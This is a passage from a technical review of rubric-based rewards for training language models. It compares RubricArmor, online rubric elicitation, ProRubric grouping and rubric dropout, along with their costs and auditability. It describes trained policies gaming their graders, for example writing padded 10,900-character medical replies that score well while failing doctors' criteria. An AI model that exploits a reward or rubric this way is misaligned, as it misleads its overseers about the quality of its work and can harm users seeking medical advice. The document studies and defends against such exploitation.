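Every policy started from the same model and used the same prompts, so this is close to the direct comparison that the studies of rubric exploitation lacked. The unrefined rubric had a lower win rate than all three learned reward models, while the fully refined one beat them all on both measures. But the learned reward models had 8 billion parameters and only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to learn from, whereas GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may have favoured the rubrics, although it also labelled the comparisons for the learned models. The HealthBench gain is more convincing because doctors wrote those criteria.

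In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. When the rubrics were refined on four varied pairs, the decline came much later. These runs didn't include the learned reward models, so they don't show which kind of reward delays the decline longer. Even the refined rubrics were poor at comparing strong answers, matching GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

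### Attacking a rubric before training

Strong answers don't show how a bad answer could score well. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present RubricArmor, a method in which a language model deliberately writes a complete answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but fails the task. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

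In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia therefore got full marks until the repair added a factual check.

Across nine test sets, rubrics from RubricArmor averaged 77.1% accuracy at picking the better of two responses, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

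The researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, it beat the direct rubrics by 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.7 for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three. These scores come from the end of training, so they are only indirect evidence that the policies found fewer exploits.

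### Adding criteria as the policy changes

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) watch the policy during training, whereas an attacker has to guess what it will do. For each prompt, they compare eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric before the next update.

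Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that people care about lowers that limit if the judge applies it correctly.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared changing criteria with fixed rubrics written by people. The changing criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% when the earlier version came from the previous training step, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after correction for length. Adding the general requirements from the checklist study to every fixed rubric gave almost the same length-corrected rate, 30.3%. On Arena-Hard, the changing criteria scored 56.5%, compared with 53.8% for the fixed rubrics with the general requirements and 52.4% for the fixed rubrics alone.

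### Stopping easy criteria from outweighing a critical one

Good criteria can still produce a bad reward if a policy can make up for missing the most important one by meeting easier ones. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The critical criterion, with a weight of 5, is that the answer sends them to a doctor. Four easier criteria, with a weight of 2 each, cover how soon to go, fluids, clothing and taking the temperature. An answer that misses only the critical criterion scores 8/13, while one that meets it and only one easy criterion scores 7/13.

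*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes ProRubric, a method that groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For example, one group might contain the advice to see a doctor and how soon to go, and another might contain the three criteria on home care.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything except seeing a doctor | 8/13 | 6/13 |
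| Meets seeing a doctor and how soon | 7/13 | 7/13 |
| Meets seeing a doctor and fluids | 7/13 | 0 |

Grouping ranks the second answer above the first, but it gives the third a zero even though that answer gets the critical decision right, so the designer has to choose the groups carefully. Raising the critical weight above 6 would also rank the second answer above the first, and would treat the third more fairly. But in a rubric with 30 criteria, an answer can earn many more points elsewhere, so the critical weight may need to be much higher.

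Grouping also changes what the policy gains from improving. If $p_j$ is the chance of meeting criterion $j$ and the criteria are independent, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the same group, $W_k$ is the group's weight and $W$ is the total weight. Suppose the policy says how soon to go 90% of the time but recommends a doctor only 10% of the time. With a weighted sum, a small improvement on the doctor criterion is worth 2.5 times as much as the same improvement on timing. With the grouping, it is worth nine times as much.

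ProRubric forms two to five groups for each prompt, and a language model rewrites each group as one description. Each description includes a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. A language model then scored it for coverage, using HealthBench's detailed criteria, and for appropriateness, using criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training.

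| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing how the criteria were combined reduced the exploitation, but changing their weights or shortening the answers didn't. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, while ProRubric's policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

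ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material can still raise the score. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well in medicine, but in science only ProRubric's rewritten groups helped much. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same medical dataset, a simpler method, did even better on appropriateness. It scored 66.3, well above the untrained model, but lowered scores on some other tests.

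A designer can look for this problem before training by editing answers and measuring how the reward changes. On 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, roughly as much as deleting the key advice did.

### Hiding part of the rubric

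In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the responses can still be compared fairly. The aim is to stop a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time.

Suppose two responses each lead a third by 4 points, one because of a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of disappearing, the first lead vanishes half the time and the second only one time in 16. Both leads shrink by half on average, but the second varies much less. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

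They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using test prompts and criteria that didn't appear in training. The table shows Claude's percentage scores.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
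| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline, but scores still fell after the peak. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak, near step 240, would have given a better policy than training with dropout to steps 400–600. Dropout is therefore most useful to a designer who can't afford a strong judge to find the peak. Hiding about 60% of the criteria gave a medical score of 27.7, worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

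The medical gains are uncertain because the researchers trained most configurations only once. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with 50% dropout, the runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains are larger at 8 billion parameters and appear at all three model sizes.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a policy can still get credit from one while the other is hidden. When each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, both copies are hidden only a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group raised the scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

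### The cost of judging

A training step with 64 prompts, 8 responses to each and 20 criteria needs 10,240 verdicts, while a learned reward model would produce only 512 scores. A judge can return all 20 verdicts for a response in one call, which reduces the number of calls to 512, but judges may be less accurate when they evaluate many criteria at once.

*Rubric Dropout* gives the prices of its two judges. GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15. Suppose each prompt and response take up 2,000 tokens, each criterion 25 and each verdict 10. A run of 300 steps would then cost approximately:

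| Judge | One call per response | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $950 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1,610 | $19,100 |

Having the judge reason before each verdict would raise these costs, and reusing the shared part of the input across calls would lower them. Running an open judge on one's own hardware still takes compute time. In the checklist study, judging took about 30 times as long as training the policy.

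Of the repairs, dropout adds no calls, and ProRubric needs at most 2,560 verdicts per step because it has no more than five groups. Rezaei and colleagues' method would add 512 comparisons and 64 calls to merge duplicates per step. Eight extra criteria per prompt would raise the number of verdicts to 14,336 per step.

RubricArmor instead requires more model calls before training. A round that ends in a repair takes at least six calls, so seven such rounds for each of 2,000 prompts would take at least 84,000, though in practice more than half of the prompts stop early. By comparison, training on those prompts for three passes, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, requires judging 48,000 responses.

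### The cost of expert time

Rezaei and colleagues trained on 49,082 criteria written by people, about 10 per general prompt and 18 per expert prompt. At three minutes each, writing them would take about 2,450 hours. The benefit over rubrics written by o3-mini was mixed. In general training, human rubrics gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate (46.4% compared with 39.5%), but the two were nearly equal after length correction (28.0% and 28.2%). On expert questions, the policy trained on human rubrics also did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but scores on GPQA-Diamond were about the same.

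Experts also have to check the judge. To choose a judge, Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on two to six responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The judges they tested agreed less with people on expert questions than on general ones.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) estimate how much expert feedback a changing rubric needs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When Qwen3-8B began to exploit the grader, Claude reviewed new stories and rewrote the rubric. This took about 3,000 expert reviews, roughly a fiftieth of the number needed to train directly on the expert's scores, but achieved at most 35% of the improvement from direct training. None of the rewrites brought much further gain.

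Fine-tuning the grader on roughly 7,500 of the expert's written reviews achieved about 80% of the improvement. At ten minutes per story, that would be 1,250 hours of a human expert's time instead of 500. The fine-tuned grader learned much more from the expert, but its standards are in its parameters, where a designer can't read or edit them. On a second task, planning alignment experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt.

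### What the repairs do to readability

*Chasing the Tail* and RubricArmor finish revising the criteria before training starts, so an auditor can read the same rubric that will be used to train the policy. If a developer also publishes RubricArmor's failed answers, the auditor can see why each repair was needed and test whether it works.

ProRubric leaves fewer verdicts to check, but each one is harder to interpret. If an answer fails a group, the verdict doesn't show which requirement the answer missed or whether the failure clause applied. The judge might also give credit for a group when the answer meets only part of it, which was the most common error in the Scale AI study of rubric exploitation. An auditor might have to check as many as 25,000 grouping decisions and the same number of failure clauses, because there are 5,000 prompts with up to five groups each.

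Dropout leaves every criterion and weight as written, but the reward at each step depends on which criteria are kept. The researchers generate this selection from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so an auditor who has the code can reproduce it. The researchers can also keep recording the score on the full rubric, since the judge still grades all the criteria.

Criteria added during training are much harder to follow. Three passes over Rezaei and colleagues' 1,500 general prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt in each pass, would add roughly 36,000 criteria to the original 15,528. Reading the additions at one minute each would take about 600 hours. The average reward also can't be compared between steps, because it can rise when the new criteria are easier to meet. An auditor would need the rubric from every step to recompute the rewards, and a fixed rubric to tell whether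 the policy was improving.
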